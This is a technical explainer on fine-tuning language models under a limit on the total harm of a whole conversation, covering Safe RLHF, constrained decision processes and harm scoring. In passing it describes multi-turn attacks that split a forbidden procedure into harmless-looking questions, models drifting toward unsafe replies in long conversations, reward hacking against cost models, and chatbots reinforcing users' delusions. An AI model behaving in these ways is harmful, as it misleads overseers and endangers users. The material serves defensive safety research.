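# Limiting the total harm of a whole conversation when fine-tuning a language model

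## What a limit on a whole conversation is, and why limiting single replies does not provide it

Companies that offer chatbots begin with a language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. They then fine-tune it, training it further on much less data until it answers users the way the companies want. Part of that work is to keep the model from causing harm, for example by explaining how to build a weapon or recommending a diet to someone with an eating disorder. Developers mostly do this one reply at a time. But users have whole conversations with the model, which can run to hundreds of exchanges, and the harm a conversation causes depends on everything the model wrote in it.

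A limit on the whole conversation is a ceiling on the total. Call one user message and the model's reply to it a turn, and number the turns of a conversation from 1 to T. Give the reply at turn t a harm score c_t, which is zero if the reply adds no harm and grows with the harm it adds. (The literature usually calls this number a cost.) The total C is the sum of the scores, and the limit d is the largest total that the developer will accept:

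C = c_1 + c_2 + … + c_T ≤ d

A cap on each reply does not by itself keep the conversation's total within the limit. Suppose the cap is 0.5 and d is 2. If every reply in a 20-turn conversation scores 0.4, each one is under the cap, but the total is 8, four times the limit. The developer could lower the cap to d/T, here 0.1, so that no 20-turn conversation could exceed the limit. But that cap would also forbid a reply that scores 0.3 in a conversation where every other reply scores 0, and the developer would have to lower it further for longer conversations.

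### Fine-tuning on preferences

Neither helpfulness nor harm is easy to write down as a formula, so developers ask people to compare. An annotator sees a prompt x and two replies to it, and marks the better one. From many such pairs the developer fits a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a reply y and returns a single number R(x, y). The link between the numbers and the annotators' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If y_w is the winning reply and y_l the losing one, then

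P(y_w beats y_l) = e^R(x, y_w) / (e^R(x, y_w) + e^R(x, y_l)) = σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l)),

where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) is the logistic function. Two replies with equal scores each win half the time, and a lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning. Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the choices the annotators actually made come out as probable as possible. Only differences enter the formula. Scores of 3 and 2 predict the same choices as scores of 103 and 102, so a reward model can rank replies but has no built-in line between an acceptable reply and an unacceptable one.

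The next step is reinforcement learning. The language model, now treated as a policy π that gives each possible reply a probability, writes replies to a large set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts probability towards the replies with high scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its weakness is that the reward model is reliable only for replies roughly like those it was fitted on. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safe RLHF* that long training against the same reward model easily leads to reward hacking, in which scores keep rising while the replies get no better.

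Developers therefore add a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty. They keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, the reference model π_ref, and subtract β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) from the reward of each reply. With β = 0.1, a reply that the policy produces eight times as often as the reference model loses about 0.2 points. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches a similar end without a reward model. It trains the policy on the annotated pairs themselves, with the loss

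−log σ( β · [ log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ] ).

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the bracket is zero. It grows as the policy makes the preferred reply more probable, or the rejected reply less probable, than the reference model did. DPO is simpler to run than RLHF and takes less compute, but it treats conversations the same way. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that common objectives of both kinds score complete replies to fixed prompts.

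### Safe RLHF and what its constraint covers

The attempt to add an explicit limit on harm to this procedure goes back to October 2023, when a group at Peking University posted the first version of *Safe RLHF* (2023). The paper starts from a problem with annotation. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a model can refuse, which is harmless but unhelpful, or answer thoroughly, which is helpful but harmful. An annotator who has to pick the better reply must weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, and different annotators weigh them differently.

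Dai and colleagues had annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Annotators first marked each of two replies as safe or unsafe, with a reply counting as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, including hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. They then ranked the two replies by helpfulness and, independently, by harmlessness. Agreement between annotators was 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall preference.

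The helpfulness rankings went into an ordinary reward model. For harmlessness the group built a cost model c(x, y), in which a higher number means a more harmful reply. A plain Bradley-Terry fit would have ranked replies by harm without any zero point, and a limit needs one. So they added the safe/unsafe mark to the loss as a sign s, which is +1 for an unsafe reply and −1 for a safe one. For a pair in which y_a is the more harmful reply and y_b the less harmful,

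loss = −log σ(c(x, y_a) − c(x, y_b)) − log σ(s_a · c(x, y_a)) − log σ(s_b · c(x, y_b)).

The last two terms push the cost of unsafe replies above zero and that of safe replies below it. One can read them as two more Bradley-Terry comparisons, each against an imaginary reply with a cost of zero, exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. With these terms, the cost model correctly classified 95.62% of replies as safe or unsafe on first-round data, while a model fitted to the rankings alone managed 55.4%, only slightly better than chance.

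What the group would have liked to demand is a cost of at most zero for every reply to every prompt. They judged this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and settled for the mean. With the KL penalty included, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) puts the resulting problem in one line:

maximise E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ

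Here E is the average over prompts and the policy's replies to them, KL is the average of the log ratio above, and τ is the threshold. Dai and colleagues set τ at 0 in their first round of training and at −3 afterwards. They penalized the policy by λ times the cost, raising λ during training when the mean cost was above the threshold and lowering it when the mean cost was below. They also tried seven fixed values of λ between 0.01 and 100. Very low values favored helpfulness at the expense of safety, very high values did the reverse, and even moderate values did worse than adjusting λ during training.

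Training started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and went through three rounds. In each round, the researchers generated replies with the current model, had annotators label them, fitted a new reward model and a new cost model, and ran reinforcement learning. From the second round on, they also tried by hand to provoke harmful replies and added the prompts that worked to the prompt set. On the evaluation prompts, annotators flagged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's replies as harmful, compared with 2.45% for the final model, Beaver-v3. When human judges compared the models in pairs, Beaver-v3 scored 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness on the Elo scale used in chess.

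These results come from models that nobody would deploy now, and others have since modified the method. Chittepu and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), object that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets the threshold, and they replace its limit on the mean with a high-confidence requirement. SafeDPO, by Kim and colleagues, replaces the reinforcement learning with supervised learning on preference data.

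Safe RLHF constrains the cost of a single reply, averaged over prompts. An average allows bad replies as long as good ones offset them. If 90% of replies have a cost of −4 and 10% have a cost of +6, the mean is exactly −3, so the model meets the stricter of the two thresholds even though one reply in ten is unsafe. Summing such costs over a conversation would make things worse, since nineteen courteous replies at −3 would more than offset a twentieth at +50. A harm score that is to be summed must therefore not go below zero. Dai and colleagues also list as a limitation that the method works within single-turn conversations, and they left an extension to several turns for later.

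### Small risks over many turns

Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of giving an unsafe reply at each turn, and that the turns are independent. The chance of at least one unsafe reply in a 20-turn conversation is then 1 − 0.99^20, or 18.2%. The average number of unsafe replies per conversation is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. This is slightly more than 0.182 because 1.7% of conversations contain two or more unsafe replies, and the average counts every one.

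| Turns | Chance of at least one unsafe reply | Average number of unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.05 |
| 20 | 18.2% | 0.2 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1 |

To get the figure for 20 turns back down to 1%, the developer would need a per-turn rate of about 0.05%, twenty times lower. Beaver-v3's 2.45%, repeated over 20 independent turns, comes to a 39% chance of at least one harmful reply. (This is an illustration only. The evaluation prompts were chosen to provoke harm, and most conversations contain few such prompts.)

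The two right-hand columns are easy to confuse because their values nearly agree when they are small. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million risk of a harmful output. That makes one harmful output a day on average. They treat this average as roughly equal to the chance of at least one harmful output, which is actually about 63%.

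Their measurements show how much a single test can miss. They put 313 harmful requests to five models, without using tricks to get round the safety training. When they took one reply per request, always choosing the most probable next word, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they drew 10,000 random replies per request, it answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. These results show that a model can refuse a request once and still have a small probability of complying with it, although the replies were separate attempts rather than turns of a conversation, and no user asks the same thing 10,000 times in one sitting. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can look safe in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions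 of requests.

In a real conversation, each reply depends on everything said before it. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) reports an experiment in which three open-weight models each talked to a second copy of themselves that played a persistent user with a harmful aim. At the first reply, 85–100% of answers were safe, depending on the model and the prompt. The range fell to 38–61% by the sixth reply and 15–44% by the fifty-first. The exact rates are weak evidence because the experiment covers only two harmful prompts and relies on one automatic classifier. The decline is clear enough, though, to show that a rate measured at the first turn can badly understate the risk later on. Growing pressure from the user does not easily explain the decline, since the classifier rated the simulated user's messages as safer later in the conversations,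 while the replies got worse.

Dependence between replies can also lower the chance that a conversation contains an unsafe reply. If all 20 replies are unsafe in one conversation out of a hundred, and none are in the other ninety-nine, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is only 1%. Each turn still carries a 1% risk, and the average is still 0.2 unsafe replies per conversation.

The average is the same in both cases because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, even when the turns depend on one another. Li and colleagues measure a conversation's risk by this average, the expected number of unsafe replies over T turns, and prove that a training loss on single replies cannot by itself bound it. Their lower bound on the chance of at least one unsafe reply needs an extra condition. If the risk at each turn is at least p given that all earlier replies were safe, then that chance is at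 least 1 − (1 − p)^T.

### Harmless replies that add up to a harmful whole

The bad replies discussed so far were bad on their own, so a perfect filter on single replies would have stopped them. A conversation can also be harmful without containing any such reply. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines such a conversation by three conditions: the conversation as a whole violates a policy, every turn stays below the per-turn threshold when scored without its history, and a score that includes the history crosses its own threshold. In one of its examples, a user splits a forbidden procedure into narrow technical questions, each with an acceptable answer. In another, a model reveals individually harmless facts about a person until, together, they are enough to identify or target that person. The paper's test conversations are mostly synthetic,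 so they are poor evidence of how often this happens in practice.

In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) compared making a harmful request all at once with pursuing the same goal through a conversation, in which a simulated user worked through a plan step by step. Their measure of harm rose from 0.00% for the single request to 14.39% for the conversation with GPT-5-mini, from 0.76% to 42.42% with Qwen3-4B, and from 9.85% to 86.36% with Llama-3.1-8B. Some of that increase may occur because a conversation gives the model several chances to produce a harmful reply. But they had selected goals that break naturally into at least three stages of work, and a check that sees one stage at a time has little evidence of the overall goal.

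A limit on the total catches such a conversation only if each harm score measures what the reply adds to the replies before it. For example, a conversation might reveal a dangerous procedure in five fragments, one per reply, under a limit of d = 1. If each reply is scored in isolation, each might get 0.05, for a total of 0.25, and the conversation passes. If the scoring takes the earlier replies into account, the scores might be 0.05, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, because the last fragments make the earlier ones usable. The total is then 1.1, which exceeds the limit.

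Harm can build up over a conversation even when the user is not malicious. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had shown delusional thinking while using chatbots. They fitted a statistical model in which each message that endorses a delusion makes later ones more likely. This effect fades over time, but it accumulates if new messages of this kind arrive before it has faded. The strongest accumulated effect was that of the chatbot's messages on its own later messages, where the effect of one message halved after about two and a half of the chatbot's turns. The data are observational and cannot establish cause. Many participants came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so the study cannot show how common such conversations are.

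*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) also found that messages declaring romantic interest, and those in which the chatbot describes itself as sentient, are much more frequent in longer conversations. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested more recent chatbots on 677 conversation histories from 18 users and found that they still show such behaviours. Many of these messages, such as a warm word or agreement with a strange idea, would probably pass any check on a single reply.

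A developer can limit the total harm of a conversation by training on whole conversations with a penalty on the total, increasing the penalty until the totals fall. Alternatively, the developer can require each reply to add no more harm than the remaining budget, which is the limit minus the scores of all earlier turns. This per-turn rule is easier to apply during a conversation. Whether it is equivalent to a limit on the total depends on whether the developer wants to limit the average harm across conversations or the harm of every conversation, and on whether the policy has the remaining budget as an input.

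## Setting up the problem with the context as the state and a harm score for each turn

To limit the total harm of a conversation, a developer first has to define what the model chooses at each turn, what it can base the choice on, and how much harm the choice adds. The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of repeated choice, in which each choice earns a reward and changes the situation for the next one. The constrained version also gives each choice a second score, here for harm, and limits the sum of those scores.

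### The parts of the decision process

For a conversation, the parts are as follows.

- The state at turn t is the history h_t, which is everything said before the model's reply, including the user's latest message. Instructions from the developer, retrieved documents and anything else the model reads also belong to it.
- The action is the model's whole reply y_t, which the policy produces with probability π(y_t | h_t).
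- The transition is the user's next message u_(t+1). It is random, and its probability P(u_(t+1) | h_t, y_t) depends on the history and on the reply. The new history is the old one with the reply and the message added: h_(t+1) = (h_t, y_t, u_(t+1)).
- The reward r_t = r(h_t, y_t) measures how helpful the reply is.
- The harm score c_t = c(h_t, y_t) is zero or more.
- The horizon T is the largest number of turns. A conversation that ends early moves to a final state, where further turns add no reward and no harm.

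The developer then looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[r_1 + … + r_T] − KL penalty, subject to a limit d on C = c_1 + … + c_T

Limiting the average total harm across conversations is a different problem from limiting the total harm in every conversation, but both problems have the same parts. The framework also allows several harm scores, each with its own limit, so a developer could limit privacy harm and medical harm separately. Chen, As and Krause (2025) write out this general form in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*.

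Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same set-up in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, for a customer-service chatbot in a food-delivery business. Their state is the dialogue so far, the transition is the user's next message, and they limit the expected total cost. The cost is the money the chatbot spends on expensive decisions such as offering compensation, which is easy to count because the chatbot either offered compensation or did not. There is no such record of harm, so most of the difficulty in applying the framework to harm is in scoring it.

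A conversation differs from a single exchange because it has transitions between states. In fine-tuning on single prompts, the process ends after one reply. In a conversation, the user answers, and *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) stresses that this makes the next state random. The user's answer also depends partly on the model's reply. A reply may have a harm score of zero but end with an offer to go into detail, which makes a harmful request more likely at the next turn. Li, Shen and colleagues' survey of research on longer conversations, *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), distinguishes tests on fixed transcripts from tests in which the next message depends on what the model wrote. A harm total measured on a fixed transcript misses the effect of the reply on later requests, because the next message is the same whatever the model writes.

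For example, a user asks about fasting in a four-turn conversation with a limit of d = 0.5. The replies give general information (harm score 0.1), then ways to ignore hunger (0.1), then a plan for a fast of several days (0.2), and finally ways to hide the fast from family (0.3).

| Turn | Harm score | Within a flat cap of 0.3? | Remaining budget before the reply | Total after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
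| 1 | 0.1 | yes | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | yes | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | yes | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.3 | yes | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Every reply stays within a flat cap of 0.3, but the total of 0.7 exceeds the limit. After three replies, the total is only 0.1 below the limit, so a fourth reply scoring 0.1 or less, such as a suggestion to see a doctor before fasting at all, would have kept the total within it.

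Many formulations, including the one that Gao and colleagues use, multiply later rewards and costs by increasing powers of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the sums finite in a process that never ends, but it also makes later harm count less toward a limit. With γ = 0.8, the total in the example becomes 0.1 + 0.08 + 0.128 + 0.154 = 0.46, which is under the limit. A factor of 0.8 is unusually low, but even with γ = 0.99, the hundredth turn counts only 37% as much as the first. A conversation has a finite number of turns, so a developer doesn't need to discount harm, and the total C gives every turn the same weight.

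### Whole replies or single tokens as actions

A language model produces a reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so many papers treat each token as an action. Chen and colleagues do this, as does *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025), which sets a threshold on the discounted total of each kind of harm.

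| | Each reply is an action | Each token is an action |
|---|---|---|
| State | The history up to the user's latest message | All tokens so far, including those of the unfinished reply |
| Action | The whole reply | The next token |
| What follows | The user's next message | The same text plus one token, or the user's next message if the reply is finished |
| Choices in four replies of 250 tokens | 4 | 1,000 |
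| Harm score | One for each reply | One for each token, or a single score at the end of each reply |

A limit on total harm can be equivalent whether each action is a whole reply or a single token. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the same model defines a policy in both cases. If the developer assigns the reply's harm score to its last token and zero to every other token, each conversation also has the same total in both cases. A cap on the harm of each action doesn't transfer from replies to tokens in the same way. A single token rarely does harm on its own, so the reply is the natural unit for a per-turn threshold.

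The choice between tokens and turns affects training. For single replies, *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) argues for rewards on tokens, which can distinguish between the parts of a reply. For longer interactions, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue for whole turns in *Turn-PPO*. They train with a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward is still to come from a given state. Within a reply, each step adds one token to the state, but at the end of a reply a whole block of outside text is added at once. According to Li and colleagues, these two kinds of step are so different that the critic drifts towards an average that fits neither well. In their method, the critic makes one estimate per turn, and this trained better than the token-level version in their tests. Those tests used a simulated web shop and a box-pushing puzzle, with models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, so they are only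 indirect evidence about conversations with people.

In *Iterative Policy Optimization*, Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) add two practical objections to the token-level version. The training program has to pause partway through its steps to wait for a user, and a reward at the end of the conversation has to be traced back through thousands of tokens. They combine the two levels by training a function to predict, for a whole reply, the reward that the rest of the conversation will bring. An ordinary token-level algorithm then trains the model on that prediction, treating each reply as a separate problem. They tested this on negotiations between two language models. The same approach would suit harm, which could be tracked for each turn while the model is optimised token by token.

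### Why the history is enough, although the user's intent is hidden

A process has the Markov property if the current state and action determine the probabilities of everything that follows, so earlier states add no information. This holds almost by definition when the state is the whole history, because the current state then includes every earlier one. *DRIFT* (2026) makes this argument for models that revise an answer over several attempts. A shorter state may lack this property. *LMRL Gym* (2023) gives the example of using only the last token, which is not enough to determine the probabilities of the next one, and restores the property by concatenating all earlier tokens into the state.

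But users know things that they do not write. A person who asks about the effects of a medicine may be worried about a relative or may be planning to poison one, and the words can be the same. Because of such hidden facts, a conversation is strictly speaking a partially observable process. The history is still all that a policy needs. Let g be the user's goal. The history determines how probable each goal is, and averaging over the goals gives the probability of the next message:

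P(u_(t+1) | h_t, y_t) = Σ_g P(g | h_t) · P(u_(t+1) | g, h_t, y_t)

The right-hand side depends only on the history and the reply, since the sum runs over all goals. Suppose that 1% of the users with a certain history intend harm. After an ordinary answer, 60% of the users who intend harm ask what dose would be fatal, compared with 2% of everyone else. The probability of that question is 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.02, or 2.6%. If a user asks it, the probability that they intend harm rises to 0.006/0.0258, or 23%. A model with access to users' intentions would give better replies, but a model given only the text can do no better than to use all of it.

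The formula assumes that the population of users stays the same. If people who want to misuse a model learn which questions it answers, the 1% and the 60% change, and so does the process. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) models the user as an adversary instead, but its formal guarantee covers only small alterations to reference messages, such as a few changed characters, and not attacks such as Crescendo, in which the user's messages escalate in meaning.

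Some researchers use a state that is shorter than the raw history. In the same paper on certified robustness, the state is an embedding, a list of numbers that a network computes from the text. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) uses summaries of the conversation. (It also abbreviates its framework as CMDP, but the C stands for "contextual", not "constrained".) *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (2026) uses a belief about the particular user, recomputes it at every turn, and allows only plans that keep the relationship with that user safe with probability at least 1 − δ. Each of these states can at best preserve the relevant information in the history. A summary that preserves enough to predict the user's next message may still leave out the budget. For example, "The user asked about fasting and received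 advice" is true after both the first and third turns of the example, but the total harm is 0.1 after the first turn and 0.4 after the third.

The full history does contain the budget. By definition,

z_t = d − (c_1 + … + c_(t−1)),

and each earlier score depends only on an earlier history and the reply to it, both of which are part of h_t. Anyone who has the transcript, the scoring rule and the limit can therefore compute the remaining budget.

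This requires a scoring rule that always gives the same text the same score. A human annotator may score a reply differently on another day, and a language model judge may do so on another run. If scores can vary, the developer has to store each one and count the stored scores as part of the state. The argument also holds only if the whole history fits in the model's context window, which it may not in a long conversation. Even if it fits, the model would have to score its own earlier replies implicitly to work out its remaining budget, and it may not do so.

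### Comparisons do not fix the zero point

The limit d is a number on a scale, so the harm scores need a fixed zero and a fixed unit. Preference data supply neither. The Bradley-Terry formula contains only the difference between two scores. An amount k(h) that raises or lowers all scores for the history h therefore cancels out when annotators compare two replies y_a and y_b:

[c(h, y_a) + k(h)] − [c(h, y_b) + k(h)] = c(h, y_a) − c(h, y_b),

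so the predicted choices are the same as before. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a proposition about reward models, and k can be different for every prompt. Collecting more comparisons does not help. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), the fitted scores converge to the true ones only up to an additive constant.

The shift k(h) does not affect which reply to a single history is best, but the shifts add k(h_1) + … + k(h_T) to a conversation's total. If the fitted scores in the fasting example are all 0.1 too low, they are 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the conversation passes with a total of 0.3. If they are all 0.1 too high, the total is 1.1. The comparisons fit both sets of scores as well as they fit the correct ones.

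The unit is also a problem, because a gap between two Bradley-Terry scores measures how consistently annotators agree on which reply is more harmful, not how much more harmful it is. The gap is 4.6 points if 99% of annotators find a rude reply more harmful than a polite one, and it is the same if 99% find instructions for a bomb more harmful than the polite one.

A developer who sets the score of a refusal to zero at every history, and measures the other replies from there, is already making an absolute judgement. That judgement is sometimes wrong, because a bare refusal can harm a user who has just described an overdose. Collecting absolute labels openly is more honest, as Dai and colleagues did in Safe RLHF when they added safe/unsafe labels to the comparisons.

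In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue that those labels are too weak. Five replies to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels, so they say the comparisons can push a safe reply's harm score above zero merely because other replies are safer. This count assumes that each label enters the loss once. In the loss that Dai and colleagues published, each comparison includes the labels of both its replies, so ten comparisons come with twenty label terms. If the scores could take any values, minimizing this loss would leave no safe reply with a score above zero. Suppose the highest-scoring safe reply had a positive score. In each comparison that includes this reply, its label term would pull the score down with a slope of more than 0.5, while the comparison term would push it up with a slope of at most 0.5, so lowering the score would reduce the loss.

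Pandit and colleagues' practical evidence is stronger. When a novelist asked how a character might pick a lock, one reply recommended calling a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model gave that reply a cost of 0.80, which counts as unsafe, while Pandit and colleagues' classifier, trained directly on safe/unsafe labels, gave it 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they replaced the cost model with this classifier and kept Safe RLHF's training method, the share of replies that human reviewers judged safe rose from 64.0% to 75.3%. The labels may not account for all of the gain, because the prompts came from their own collection and the classifier also had different training data.

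A classifier's output measures how likely a reply is to be unsafe, not how much harm it does. An output of 0.6 means that the classifier is 60% sure that the reply is unsafe, so a mild insult can get a higher number than a half-finished recipe for a poison. Adding up these outputs estimates the number of unsafe replies, which is reasonable to limit if all unsafe replies are about equally bad. Otherwise, the labels need to be grades of harm, each defined by a description. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to grade harm this way, with a number between 0 and 1. The number is near 0 for refusals and warnings, low for general background, and high for instructions that someone could act on.

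### Scores below zero let good turns pay for bad ones

Harm scores that can be negative, like those from the cost model in Safe RLHF, are unsuitable for summing over a conversation because safe turns offset harmful ones. Under a limit of 0, nine safe turns at −0.5 and one harmful turn at +4 add up to −0.5, so the conversation passes. A model trained under such a limit could learn to make small talk that lowers the total enough to allow a harmful turn later.

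*Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) grades replies on a signed scale from −3 to 3, where −3 is extremely harmful content, 0 is a bare refusal and 3 is a thorough and empathetic attempt to dissuade the user. This scale is more informative for comparing two replies than one whose best score is "harmless". But if the scores were summed over a conversation, one excellent reply would cancel out one extremely harmful reply.

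We can fix this by replacing each negative score with zero before adding. The ten turns above then total 4. Adding 0.5 to every score would also remove the negative numbers, but a harmless reply scored at −0.2 would then add 0.3 to the total, and a long enough harmless conversation would exceed any limit. Replacing negative scores with zero requires that zero mean "adds no harm", so it depends on the absolute labels. Credit for good replies can go into the reward, where it cannot offset harm.

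Requiring scores to be zero or more also ensures that the running total never falls, so a conversation that has exceeded its limit stays over it, and one that ends within the limit was within it at every turn. If scores could be negative, a conversation could exceed the limit at turn 5 and be back under it at turn 10, even though the user would already have what the model wrote at turn 5.

### The scorer must see the history

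The judging prompt in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* includes the user's goal and one reply but none of the earlier replies, so the judge cannot score what the reply adds to them.

To make that precise, let H_t be the harm of everything the model has said up to and including turn t, on an absolute scale that starts at H_0 = 0, and define

c_t = H_t − H_(t−1).

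In the total, every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only the last one remains:

C = (H_1 − H_0) + (H_2 − H_1) + … + (H_T − H_(T−1)) = H_T

A limit on the sum of these scores is therefore a limit on the harm of the finished conversation. Suppose a model reveals a procedure in three replies, and the harm of everything said so far is 0.05 after the first reply, 0.20 after the second and 0.80 after the third. The scores are the increase in harm from each reply, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.60, and they add up to 0.80. If a judge rated each reply in isolation and gave each one 0.05, the total would be 0.15.

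The scores are never negative as long as H never falls. That is mostly realistic, since a model cannot unsay anything, but corrections are an exception. If a model states a dangerous dose and corrects it one turn later, H might reasonably fall from 0.4 to 0.1. The rubric in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* treats a reply that corrects earlier harmful content as harmless, so its score is zero rather than negative. Replacing H with its highest value so far has the same effect. The total is then the peak, here 0.4. This counts harm that the model has since corrected, which is a cautious choice, because the user may have acted on the first dose before reading the second. Replacing each negative score with zero can give a larger total. If H rises from 0 to 0.3, falls to 0.1 and returns to 0.3, the peak is 0.3, but the rises add up to 0.5.

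The user's messages can also change H. If a user who has received ordinary facts about a medicine then announces a plan to poison someone, the earlier replies look worse, and H may jump before the model answers. The next reply would then get a high score even if it were a perfect refusal, and no policy can keep a limit that a user's message can break. The developer can avoid this by measuring H just before and just after the reply, with the user's message included both times, and using the difference as the reply's score. The sum of the scores then excludes the jumps that the user caused and equals the harm that the replies added, given what the conversation had revealed when the model wrote them.

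Human and automatic scorers can both do this if they see the transcript. The rubric just mentioned has a separate grade, −2, for replies whose wording is harmless but which convey harmful content within the full conversation. But scorers that see the transcript can still be unreliable. Mishra and colleagues tested three models on 972 three-turn conversations, made up of 750 human-written attempts to lead a model gradually into harm and 222 ordinary chats. They measured the chance that a model ranks a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. Qwen3Guard reached 0.997, a small model of their own reached 0.919, and Llama Guard 3 reached only 0.695, although both guard models had been almost perfect on synthetic conversations. Because the harmful and harmless conversations came from different collections, a model could partly succeed by recognising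 their style. The measure also tests only ranking, so even 0.997 does not show that a model's scores would give the right total when added up.

### Scoring errors add up over the turns

A small error in scoring each reply can use up most of a conversation's harm limit. If the scorer gives each reply 0.02 too much, the errors add up to 0.4 over 20 turns. With d = 0.5, that leaves only 0.1 for actual harm, and a model that keeps to the limit will refuse requests it should have answered. If the scorer instead gives each of 20 mildly harmful replies 0.02 too little, a conversation with a measured total of 0.5 has a true total of 0.9. In the four-turn example, the same error changes the total by only 0.08, which doesn't change the verdict.

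Random errors in the scores partly cancel only if they can be both positive and negative. If such errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.02, their total over 20 turns has a standard deviation of about 0.09. But scores can't be negative, so for a harmless reply, negative errors become zero while positive errors remain. If the errors are normally distributed, a harmless reply then scores 0.008 on average, and 20 such replies add 0.16 to the total, almost a third of the limit.

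Pandit and colleagues report that their classifier's safe/unsafe labels agree with human judgements about 92% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would agree with people on every turn of a 20-turn conversation only about 19% of the time. Their evaluation data included attempts to trick the model, so agreement on everyday conversations may be higher. But reward hacking can make the errors worse, because training favours replies whose harm the scorer underestimates. Errors that average zero on the labelled data can therefore become underestimates on the replies the trained model tends to produce.

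A developer who knows the largest likely error per turn, ε, can lower the limit from d to d − Tε. For 20 turns and an error of 0.02, the developer would train with a limit of 0.1 to guarantee a total of at most 0.5. The developer could also count every score below a small cut-off as zero. Harmless turns would then add nothing to the total, but small harms could build up uncounted. With a cut-off of 0.05, 20 replies that each add 0.04 would count as zero, although they add 0.8 in total.

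It helps more to derive all the scores from one running measure. If a scorer reads the whole conversation at every turn and overrates H by 0.02 each time, the increments still add up to its last reading, so the total is wrong by 0.02 instead of 0.4. For random errors, the developer should use the highest reading so far. Over 20 harmless turns with a standard deviation of 0.02, that reading averages about 0.04 if the errors are independent. Adding up every rise from one reading to the next would let the errors accumulate again, because each recovery from a dip would count as new harm. The method fails if the scorer's error grows with the length of the text, for example if it tends to rate conversations as more harmful just because they are longer. The developer therefore has to compare its readings with human judgements at the lengths that users' conversations reach.

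## Choosing the limit: on average, with high probability, or in every conversation

Once every reply has a harm score, every conversation has a total harm C. This total varies because users write different things and the model picks its words partly at random. A developer who sets a limit of d must also decide how often, if ever, a conversation may exceed it.

Suppose two policies are compared in ten-turn conversations. Policy A does no harm in 98% of conversations, but in the other 2%, one reply, equally likely to come at any turn, has a harm score of 10. Policy B adds 0.02 with every reply, so each conversation totals 0.2. Both policies have a mean total harm of 0.2 per conversation.

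Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) list seven common forms of safety limit in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The table restates them for a conversation and gives the figures for the two policies. In the table, u_t is 1 if the reply at turn t is unsafe (in this example, if it scores 1 or more) and 0 otherwise, δ is a small probability, and b is a cap on a single reply.

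| What the developer limits | Formula | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean total | E[c_1 + … + c_T] ≤ d | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Expected number of unsafe replies | E[u_1 + … + u_T] ≤ d | 0.02 | 0 |
| Chance of any unsafe reply | P(u_t = 1 for some t) ≤ δ | 2% | 0% |
| Mean at each turn | E[c_t] ≤ d_t for every t | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Total in every conversation | P(c_1 + … + c_T ≤ d) = 1 | up to 10 | 0.2 |
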